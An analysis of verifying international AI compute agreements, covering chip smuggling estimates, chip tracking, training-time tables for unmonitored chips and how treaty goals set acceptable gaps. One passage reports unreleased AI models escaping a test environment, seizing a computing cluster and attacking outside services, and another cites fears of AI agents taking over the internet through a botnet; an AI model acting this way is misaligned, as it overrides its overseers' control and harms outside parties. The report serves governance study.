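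Part of their evidence comes from customs records. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears in China's records as Taiwanese. The servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. The true figure could be lower, because the customs category also includes ordinary servers. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $11 billion would buy about 600,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

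An earlier comparison, Isabel Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found a smaller gap of the same kind. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs records can reveal such a gap without anyone admitting to smuggling, but they miss chips in Malaysia that Chinese companies use over the internet. Those chips would count as covered only if Malaysia joined the agreement or China had to report the compute its companies rent abroad.

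### Chips made in China

Secret production is a smaller worry for now, because China's known production is small. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

Many Chinese AI processors are much weaker than an H100, so counts of them can't be compared directly with H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI processors, while the entire legal stock is 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

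Huawei's output is a small percentage of Nvidia's, but it can still be a lot of compute. The world's stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and growth of about 2.6-fold a year would add 32 million in 2026. Even if Nvidia made all 32 million, Huawei would make less than 1.3 million. If outsiders missed half of Huawei's output, the gap could be as large as 640,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as are thought to have been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. This is an upper bound because Nvidia does not make all the world's AI chips, but a gap near that size would be reason for a verifier to want access to Chinese factories as well as Western sales records.

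Customs and production data provide a partial check on these estimates. Epoch AI used them to find that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, compared with 72 percent in the United States. Its ownership data put Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent. Adding the smuggled chips raises that share to more than 8 percent, which closes much of the gap. The rest of the gap may mean little, because the two sets of figures cover different periods.

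### How a verifier can limit the unknown

Evidence of specific hidden chips establishes only a minimum number. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the number of diverted chips. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) likewise treat the AI clusters that researchers have confirmed in China as a lower bound. A verifier also needs an upper bound, and the most direct way to get one is to find out how many chips exist.

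**Production and sales records.** A few companies design nearly all the chips that matter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. With their records, a verifier could calculate

missing chips = chips made − chips declared − chips unsold or in transit − chips destroyed

Suppose the companies have made 10 million chips. Owners worldwide declare 9 million, another 600,000 are in warehouses or in transit, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of 100,000. At most 300,000 of these companies' chips can be in hidden clusters. This calculation doesn't show who has them, and it doesn't include chips from factories that don't keep honest records.

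Public data are too rough for this calculation. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its estimate of the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents (*Changelog*, 2026). That error was larger than the central estimate of all the compute smuggled into China. A verifier would need the manufacturers' records, preferably with a serial number for every chip.

A verifier would also have to allow for the delay between a chip's sale and its first use, or it could mistake chips still awaiting installation for a large hidden stock. Chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may not be in use until weeks or months later. When the world's stock is growing 2.6-fold a year, chips delivered in the past month make up almost 8 percent of it.

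Sales records are least reliable after the first sale. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, and said in defence that Nvidia did not know. Whether or not that is true, a manufacturer's list of buyers does not show who has the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that enforcing American policy requires something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, in which sellers must check who their customers are.

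**Tracking from factory to destruction.** A verifier can avoid some of these problems by following each chip after its sale. Scher and Thiergart propose first locating the chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keeping them under observation. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. This could begin at once if governments let inspectors in.

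New chips could instead report their own location. Each would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it was. Owners might prefer this because it need not reveal an exact address, but it works only if a state that holds the chips cannot extract their secret keys.

Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and many small sites can work together as one large one. The main weakness of tracking is that it misses chips bought before it began. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, tracked chips would make up 60 percent of all computing power after one year, 84 percent after two and 94 percent after three. The untracked chips would be a shrinking share of the total, but they could do as much work as before, at least until they wore out.

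**Satellite images and power data** can reveal large sites. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts, and Baker and colleagues note that large AI data centres often have their own electrical substations or stand next to power plants. A verifier that surveyed a whole country could become fairly confident that the country had no new, undeclared site of that size. A site with 1,000 H100s would draw only 1.4 megawatts, as many ordinary businesses do. Water use is an even weaker clue, because some data centres use large amounts for cooling and others use none.

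Satellite images also cannot show which chips are inside a building, and Baker and colleagues regard them only as a supplement to stronger methods. Epoch AI's public map of large data centres still covers a minority of the world's estimated AI compute, so a site's absence from the map is weak evidence that the site does not exist.

**Intelligence and whistleblowers.** People can report things that no instrument would detect, such as a second set of records or a factory that makes more chips than it declares. One report can also expose years of earlier cheating. Epoch AI assumed a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illegal trades, partly because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace past shipments, though usually after the chips have arrived.

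Investigators might detect a smaller share of the compute a state hides from a treaty than of the chips smugglers move. Smugglers have to get chips across borders and find customers, which gives journalists a chance to meet them. A government that diverted chips from its own factories would not have to do either. But a large hidden data centre needs builders and staff, any of whom could reveal it.

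How long a hidden cluster stays secret depends on the chance that at least one of these methods exposes it. If that chance is 5 percent a month, the cluster has even odds of staying secret for about 13 months. If it is 2 percent a month, the cluster has even odds of staying secret for nearly three years. Larger clusters should be easier to find, since they leave more chips unaccounted for and need more power and people.

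The Megaspeed case gives some idea of how large a discrepancy can become. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia took inventory at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for. The inventory did not establish where the missing processors were. There may be an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have gone to China.

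## What could a state do with the 20 percent that nobody checks?

Suppose a state has as much computing power as a million H100 chips, and a verifier monitors all but 200,000 of them. Matching the largest AI training run with a public compute estimate would take those 200,000 chips about four and a half months. If the verifier missed only 10,000 chips, the same run would take more than seven years, but the state could still exceed one draft treaty's training limit within three days.

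### From chips to training runs

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If the uncovered chips achieve 40 percent of that speed, together they perform

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second

In 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the 200,000 uncovered chips (20 percent) could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. With 50,000 uncovered chips (5 percent), the total would be about 1.6 × 10^26, and with 10,000 (1 percent), about 3 × 10^25.

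Epoch AI has estimated how much computation went into hundreds of AI models. The highest estimate, according to Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Many recent models needed far less. In December 2026 Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the state of the art. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

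The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP in order to postpone AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The table shows how long the uncovered chips would need for runs of different sizes, using Epoch AI's estimates for the three older models.

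| Training run | FLOP | 20% uncovered | 5% uncovered | 1% uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the draft treaty | 10^24 | 3.5 hours | 14 hours | 3 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10^24 | 14 hours | 2.3 days | 12 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3 days | 12 days | 2 months |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 14 days | 2 months | 9.5 months |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 2.4 months | 9.5 months | 4 years |
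| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10^26 | 4.5 months | 18 months | 7.4 years |

Developers rarely want a training run to last for years. Epoch AI calculates that running for more than about nine months is a poor use of resources, because the developer could start later with better chips and methods. A 5 percent gap in coverage would leave too little compute to train another GPT-6 Astra in that time. But a state whose rivals had all agreed to stop would lose less by being slow, and might accept a longer run.

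Closing the gap far enough to enforce the draft treaty would be very hard. About 320 chips, or 0.03 percent of the state's million, could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and they expect states to adjust it. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be easier to police because a violator would need a hundred times as many chips, about 32,000, to reach it in the same time.

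These times are rough estimates. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate, and many of those are the newest leading models. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in one list and 2.1 × 10^26 in another.

The chips may also be faster than the example assumes. The figure of 10^15 operations a second is roughly an H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. An H100 is almost twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by this higher speed, 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second. If the state trained its model in 8-bit, the uncovered fifth could do about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than GPT-6 Astra took. Shavit's chip-sampling figures are based on about 10^15 useful operations a second per H100,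 which is what 8-bit training would deliver at 50 percent utilisation. The operation counts are comparable because the database behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

### The same share of a larger stock

How much training a state could do with uncovered chips depends on how many it has. The percentage matters only for calculating that number. A 2 percent gap in a stock of 10 million chips leaves 200,000 uncovered, as does a 20 percent gap in a stock of 1 million. Similarly, a 1 percent error at a large reprocessing plant can conceal enough plutonium for ten bombs.

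Two parties to a treaty could therefore have the same coverage and very different gaps. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the United States had 72 percent of them, the same as its share of sales since 2022, an uncovered fifth of its stock would be nearly 3 million. China had about 1.9 million, including the central estimate for smuggled chips, and a fifth of that is about 370,000. If a treaty required 80 percent coverage from both, the American gap would be nearly eight times as large as the Chinese one.

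AI companies' own stocks give a sense of what these numbers mean. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the five leading developers used the following amounts of compute in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
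| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The state in the example has about as much compute as Meta's lab. The 20 percent that nobody checks is a third of what SpaceXAI used and nearly twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, when OpenAI was already serving ChatGPT to the public and developing its next models.

### New chips and old chips

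If a treaty measured coverage by counting chips, without weighting them by performance, the verifier could badly misjudge the gap. Suppose the state has a million chips of various ages and 200,000 of them are uncovered. If those are A100s, which are about a third as fast as H100s, they are equivalent to about 67,000 H100s and could do 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If they are new chips, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, they are equivalent to 500,000 H100s and could do 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time, more than seven times as much. The verifier would report 80 percent coverage in both cases.

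Weighting chips by speed solves most of this problem for training but less of it for running finished models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's total computing speed grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that a chip's performance at running models can improve much more than its raw speed. An exemption for old chips would therefore leave out a smaller share of a state's capacity to run agents than of its H100-equivalents. If the newest chips went unchecked instead, the verifier would miss more of that capacity than it thought.

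Newer chips also need less power for the same work, which makes them easier to hide. With cooling and other equipment, 200,000 H100s would draw about 280 megawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reports that the 15 million H100-equivalents then in Epoch AI's database needed more than 10 gigawatts. At that average, 200,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 130 megawatts, although some of the difference may come from how much cooling each figure includes.

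### One site or forty

The times in the training table assume that the uncovered chips can work together. In a large training run, groups of chips each process different data, calculate how the model's weights should change, and combine their results before the next step. Chips in one building share results over very fast cables, but links between distant sites are slower, so the chips spend more time waiting. Developers can let each site work alone for longer before combining results, but the sites' versions of the model then become less alike, and the run may need more steps to reach the same quality.

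Leading companies already accept these drawbacks. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. This is good evidence that a frontier training run does not have to fit in one place, but weaker evidence that a state could split one up in secret. OpenAI and Google could buy the best connections openly, while a state would have to obtain similar links between its hidden sites without drawing attention to them.

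The loss of efficiency would depend on the links between sites, the size of the model and how often the sites combined their results, but it would have to be very large to make the uncovered fifth harmless. If distance wasted half of the chips' work, a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take nine months instead of four and a half. If it wasted 90 percent, the 200,000 chips would perform like 20,000 in one place, which could still finish a 10^26 FLOP run in less than five months.

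Splitting up the chips also changes the verifier's chance of finding them. In February 2025, xAI's first Colossus site was the largest AI data centre in the world, with 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a site of that size no longer stands out and the verifier has more of them to check. Forty sites with 5,000 H100s each would be even less conspicuous, because each would draw only about 7 megawatts.

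But finding any one of the forty sites would expose the violation. Suppose the verifier has a 5 percent chance each month of finding the single large site, and a 1 percent chance of finding each small one. If these chances are independent, it has a 33 percent chance of finding at least one of the forty in a given month. Scattering the chips helps the state only if the chance of finding each small site is less than about 0.13 percent a month, roughly one-fortieth of the chance for the large site.

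### Training, experiments and running copies

Chips can contribute to a dangerous AI system without taking part in a final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments. Other laboratories show a similar pattern. Developers test many methods at small scale before they commit to an expensive run because, as Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas put it, "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which quotes Douglas, gives Grok 4 as an example of what can go wrong. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some suspected that it lacked the rivals' improved methods.

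A secret project that needed its own experiments would have less compute for the final run. If experiments took three quarters of the uncovered chips' time over 90 days, the final run would get about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a quarter of the total in the original example, but still more than most of the 2026 Claude models used.

The state might not need to use its hidden chips for experiments. A treaty that bans only large runs leaves small ones legal, so researchers could test their methods on the 800,000 covered chips and save the hidden ones for the forbidden run. The verifier would see only permitted work. The rules for covered chips therefore affect how much the state can do with the hidden ones.

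If a treaty also restricted research, as Scher and colleagues propose, the uncovered chips would be well suited to the banned experiments. Small experiments do not depend on one another, so they can run at separate sites with ordinary connections. Their draft requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP, and the uncovered fifth could complete about 62,000 runs of that size in 90 days. It could also complete about ten GPT-4-scale runs a month. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the world's largest site could do a little over twice as many a month at the end of 2025.

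In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies report what share of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on research, even one that does not mention compute, depends on such checks, because a company could otherwise move the forbidden work to chips that nobody effectively monitors.

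Running copies of an existing model takes the least preparation. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough chips can run these *open-weight* models without training anything. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best of them were about four months behind the best closed models. The gap in cyberattack skills was six to seven months in October. These models can already do damage. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

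The 200,000 uncovered H100-equivalents could run up to about 8 million AI agents if all of them used models that need little compute, or far fewer of the most capable agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the world's chips could soon run at most nearly 2 billion such agents. The uncovered chips would be 0.4 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2026, which will be about 50 million H100-equivalents if it grows 2.6-fold during the year. Since each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips, it makes little difference whether the chips are in one building or forty.

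A state could also improve a published open-weight model. Developers first *pretrain* a model on large amounts of text, then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever works. The second stage teaches skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that the usual measure of progress in pretraining misses these gains. A state that started with an open-weight model could use all its hidden compute for the second stage, since someone else would already have done the first.

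### The same gap two years later

A gap that is acceptable when states sign a treaty may not stay acceptable, because the number of chips grows and training methods improve. Growth in chip sales has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, calculated that the total stock of chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its recent growth was slower, at 2.6-fold in a year.

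Progress in methods is harder to measure. McCandlish's disclosure set off a debate about it on the forum LessWrong. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that the disclosure looked like very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since small unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to build dangerous systems. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had been speaking of most of its models, and that the strongest ones could have taken more compute. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods developed since then would produce an equally good model with a third as much.

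If Nesov is right, one year of progress would cut the time the uncovered fifth needs to train such a model from 43 days to 14. The effect on a 1 percent gap would matter more, because the time would fall from 2.4 years to nine and a half months, close to the longest training run that Epoch AI thinks worthwhile. The threefold gain is one commenter's guess, but it is still a useful assumption as long as one also checks what happens if progress is slower.

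In the first case, a state hides 200,000 chips today and never adds another. If methods improve threefold a year, after two years those chips can do what 1.8 million chips could do with today's methods. They could produce a model as good as GPT-6 Astra in about 15 days. If methods improve only twofold a year, the hidden chips match 800,000 chips using today's methods, and the same model takes 34 days. In practice, some chips would break down, so training would take a little longer in either case.

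The gap grows much faster if coverage stays at 80 percent while the state buys new chips at the rate at which the world's stock has been growing:

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's total stock (H100-equivalents) | 1 million | 2.6 million | 6.8 million |
| Uncovered chips at 80% coverage | 200,000 | 520,000 | 1.35 million |
| Their worth with today's methods, if methods improve threefold a year | 200,000 | 1.6 million | 12 million |
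| Coverage needed to hold the uncovered chips at 200,000 | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| Coverage needed to hold their worth at today's level | 80% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

If methods improve twofold a year, the uncovered chips could do the work of about 5.4 million of today's chips after two years, and the verifier would need 99.3 percent coverage to hold that capability constant. A treaty that fixes coverage as a percentage therefore still lets uncovered capability grow many times over, unless it also stops the chip stock from growing and methods from improving.

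Lawful projects would benefit from the same growth, so the hidden project would not necessarily gain on them. The growth matters most if a certain level of capability is dangerous even when others have it too, and less if the worry is that one side will overtake the other.

Limits on training runs also have to fall as training methods become more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. A violator could then exceed the limit in 90 days with about 36 H100s, which have roughly the computing power of 110 gaming cards.

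This probably overstates the danger from very small clusters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a method makes a 10^20 FLOP run only 1.1 times as efficient but a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. A rate of progress measured on companies' largest runs would then be too high for someone with a few dozen chips, but closer to the truth for a state with 200,000 chips, whose runs could be nearly as large as the companies'.

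Proposed agreements differ on whether to let AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, would instead make all AI research public. Publication would let rivals see what the others know, but it would also give a secret project methods it might never have discovered. A participant in the LessWrong debate, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that the pause could not last as long as it does in the scenario. A ban would avoid this problem if it worked, but it would add a second prohibition to verify.

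### What a secret project needs besides chips

All these figures assume the state has everything it needs besides the chips. It would need skilled researchers who could keep the secret. It could easily copy text for pretraining, but good practice tasks for reinforcement learning take more work to create. It would also have to repair broken hardware without ordering suspicious numbers of spare parts, and find up to 280 megawatts of electricity.

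Building a new frontier model in secret would require most of these things. A team that only runs copies of a published model could be small, would need no training data, and could use however many chips it could power. Evidence that secret training is difficult is therefore less reassuring to a verifier worried about agents.

A smaller gap also makes a secret training run take longer, which gives the verifier more time to discover it, a benefit that the coverage percentages do not show. Suppose the verifier has a 5 percent chance each month of discovering the project. A state with 200,000 uncovered chips needs four and a half months for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra, and has about an 80 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. With 50,000 chips it needs 18 months, and its chance falls to 40 percent. With 10,000 it needs more than seven years and has a 1 percent chance. The contrast would be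 weaker in reality, because a smaller cluster is harder to find and because each project would also need months of construction and experiments.

Even if the project succeeds, other states may be able to withstand it. Surveys by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found that American adults were no more likely to report cyber incidents in September 2026 than in June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, although AI had become better at hacking. This finding is mildly encouraging, but the surveys cover three months and mostly concern ordinary crime. A state with millions of hidden agents could choose when to attack and concentrate on a few important targets.

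Defenders would also have advantages. In the example, they could use the 800,000 covered chips, four times as many as the secret project has, for permitted defensive work. The best closed models are months ahead of anything the project could download. But if an agreement stopped lawful AI from improving while the secret project kept training, the project would catch up with the defenders' models and then overtake them.

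## How does the purpose of an agreement change the certainty it needs?

A state with 200,000 hidden H100s could wreck a treaty against superintelligence, while the same chips would hardly affect an agreement to warn other states about AI accidents. Harack and colleagues say that the acceptable gap in compute coverage depends on the political reasons for the agreement. Negotiators can judge this more precisely by asking how much harm one missed violation would do, whether harm rises gradually or jumps at a threshold, and whether it depends on a state's absolute capability or its position relative to rivals.

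### Three tests

If a company conceals a minor accident, other companies lose a chance to learn from it, but the verifier can demand better reporting next year. A better treaty next year may come too late if a state secretly builds a system that nobody can control. The deterrence condition doesn't account for this harm to others, because it compares only what the prover would gain and lose. A detection probability that deters most provers could therefore still leave everyone else with a risk they wouldn't accept.

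If harm rises gradually with the number of hidden chips, cutting the hidden stock from 200,000 chips to 100,000 roughly halves the harm. The same cut can matter much more or much less if a dangerous project needs a minimum number of chips. If the minimum is 150,000, the cut removes the danger completely. If it is 50,000, the cut achieves little, because the prover still has enough.

A system that can design a pandemic virus is dangerous even if every rival has one too. Other dangers depend on one side's advantage over another. For example, a state that runs cyberattack agents on 200,000 hidden chips threatens a rival with 100,000 chips for defence much more than one with 5 million.

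The purpose also affects whether the verifier should work on coverage or confidence. If the likely violation is a secret project, the verifier has to extend coverage. If the likely violations are in the ordinary business of known companies, the verifier gains more from looking more closely at the chips it already covers.

### Warnings, tests and shared benefits

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes an incident that states might want to hear about. In July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident began on known hardware at a known company, so an inspector would not have learned of it by counting every chip OpenAI owned.

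Suppose that incidents occur in proportion to compute, that an alert system covers 80 percent of a state's chips, and that companies report half of the incidents on those chips. Other states then hear about 40 percent of incidents. Covering every chip would raise this to 50 percent, while persuading companies to report 90 percent of incidents on the chips already covered would raise it to 72 percent. In this example, honest reporting therefore matters much more than covering the remaining 200,000 chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that self-reporting does not replace external oversight, and lists whistleblower protection among the ways to check what companies claim.

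Most missed warnings do limited harm, but missing one about an attack still under way could be serious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. States might therefore accept loose checks on routine reports but insist on much stricter ones for incidents that could spread across borders.

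An agreement to test models before wide release is easier to verify than most other rules, because a wide release is public. A state could train a model on its 200,000 hidden chips, but as soon as a company offered the model to millions of people, the verifier could ask for the test results. But detection at release is too late for an open-weight model with a dangerous capability, because nobody can recall every copy that people have downloaded.

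When an agreement governs the release of models, compute coverage matters less than knowing that the tests were honest. Testers must see the same model that users will get, and the developer must not hide bad results. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each leading company with ongoing, employee-like access, so they can examine training as well as the finished model. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. A rule about release would still not cover models that companies use only internally, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

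Agreements can also promise benefits to states that accept limits. Scher and colleagues would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, in which countries outside the American and Chinese core follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth.

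The effect of hidden chips on such a promise depends on whether the state promised a share of its compute or a fixed amount. If the state with a million chips owes its partners a tenth of its compute, hiding 200,000 chips cheats them of 20,000 chips' worth. The harm is proportional to the gap, and the state can make up for it later. If the state promised a fixed 100,000 chips' worth, the partners could check that they received it, and the number of hidden chips would not matter.

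### Keeping a military balance

Two rivals might agree to keep equal amounts of compute for military use. A state that secretly adds 200,000 chips would have 10 percent more than its rival if the limit is 2 million each, but three times as many if the limit is 100,000. Deep cuts in military compute would therefore require better coverage than shallow ones, for the same reason that Harold Brown's double bind worked best with large nuclear arsenals.

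If an agreement is meant to preserve a military balance, the verifier needs an accurate count of the chips more than a record of what they calculate. Inspectors could count an armed force's chips while its work stayed secret. But counting military chips would not be enough if the 800,000 covered civilian chips could switch to military work overnight. A state that feared such a switch would also need fast, reliable monitoring of civilian data centres. If each side secretly kept 200,000 extra chips, both would have broken the agreement, but the balance would remain.

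The harm probably rises gradually with the size of the advantage, but it could jump if a certain lead allowed one side to disable the other's defences. A government that believes such a lead is possible will tolerate only a much smaller gap, even if its rival thinks a larger one is harmless.

### Preventing superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. They therefore propose an agreement to stop the development of superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country, because a superintelligence built anywhere could threaten everyone.

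The draft agreement divides training runs into three groups. Developers could freely carry out runs below 10^22 FLOP, would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and could not carry out runs above 10^24. To enforce this, states would register existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for missing chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

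The limit of 16 chips fits the upper training threshold well, because 16 H100s running at 40 percent of theoretical speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so a small unmonitored cluster could easily carry out a run that requires approval. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, partly to stop such clusters from becoming more useful.

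They give three reasons for the research ban. First, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. Second, a single discovery can have a larger effect. By one estimate, the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. It now takes 320 chips to reach the upper limit in 90 days, and another discovery of that size would let 44 chips do the same work. Third, somebody could find a completely different way to build AI that needs little compute, and then tracking chips would no longer reveal the danger.

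A ban on research is hard to verify, but Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Verifiers would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method in one of these runs would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research somewhere verifiers cannot see.

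A gap of 200,000 chips would be far too large for this treaty, since it equals 12,500 of the biggest clusters that anyone could keep without monitoring. Scher and colleagues reject the idea of tracking only new chips, because the risk comes from the total number of unmonitored chips. Coverage therefore matters most, although the verifier also needs high confidence that the registered chips are not doing forbidden work.

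The tolerance is lower still for a treaty meant to last for decades, because the risk accumulates. Certainty that seems high at one annual review can be inadequate over the life of the treaty. If a secret project has a 1 percent chance of succeeding each year, the chance that one succeeds within 30 years is about 26 percent. To keep the total below 1 percent, the annual chance would have to stay below about 1 in 3,000.

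A secret run just above the limit would be a serious violation, but it would probably not be catastrophic by itself. GPT-6 Astra took about 940 times as much compute as the draft permits, and it is not a superintelligence. The low limit gives the verifier a margin to find the project before it gets further.

This margin would not last without the research ban. If methods improved threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match GPT-6 Astra after a little over six years, or somewhat later if new methods help small runs less.

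Nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce superintelligence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that with today's methods the threshold is between 10^27 and 10^31 FLOP, with each tenfold step equally likely. In 90 days, the 200,000 hidden chips could not reach the bottom of that range. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a 90-day run on those chips would have nearly a 20 percent chance of crossing the threshold in two years and just over 40 percent in four. Reducing the hidden stock to 20,000 chips would lower the four-year figure to about 18 percent. The example shows why a verifier that does not know the threshold keeps gaining from better coverage.

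Scher and colleagues say they cannot predict how well their measures would prevent a covert project. Countries outside the agreement are a further threat. Leaders might eventually have to compare the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence with the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Their draft agreement also leaves existing chips in use to preserve today's useful AI, so a state that openly quit could move quickly. If all the chips and the factories that make them were gone, it might need a decade or more. The draft relies on governments to act quickly against a state that quits.

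The researchers wanted a halt before anyone trained a model that could do much of the work of AI research. They say that if such a model already exists, verifiers would have to control how people run it as well as control training. By September 2026, Amodei was attributing unusually fast progress since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. If he is right, the 200,000 hidden chips would be dangerous even if they never trained a large model, because they could run copies of existing models that search for better methods.

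How hard it is to deter a secret project depends on what its leaders believe. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone gains nothing by building it in secret. The treaty is most at risk from a government that doubts the danger, or expects to control the result and dominate its rivals. Persuading such a government of the danger could therefore reduce the certainty that others need as much as extra inspections would.

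### Slowing automated AI research

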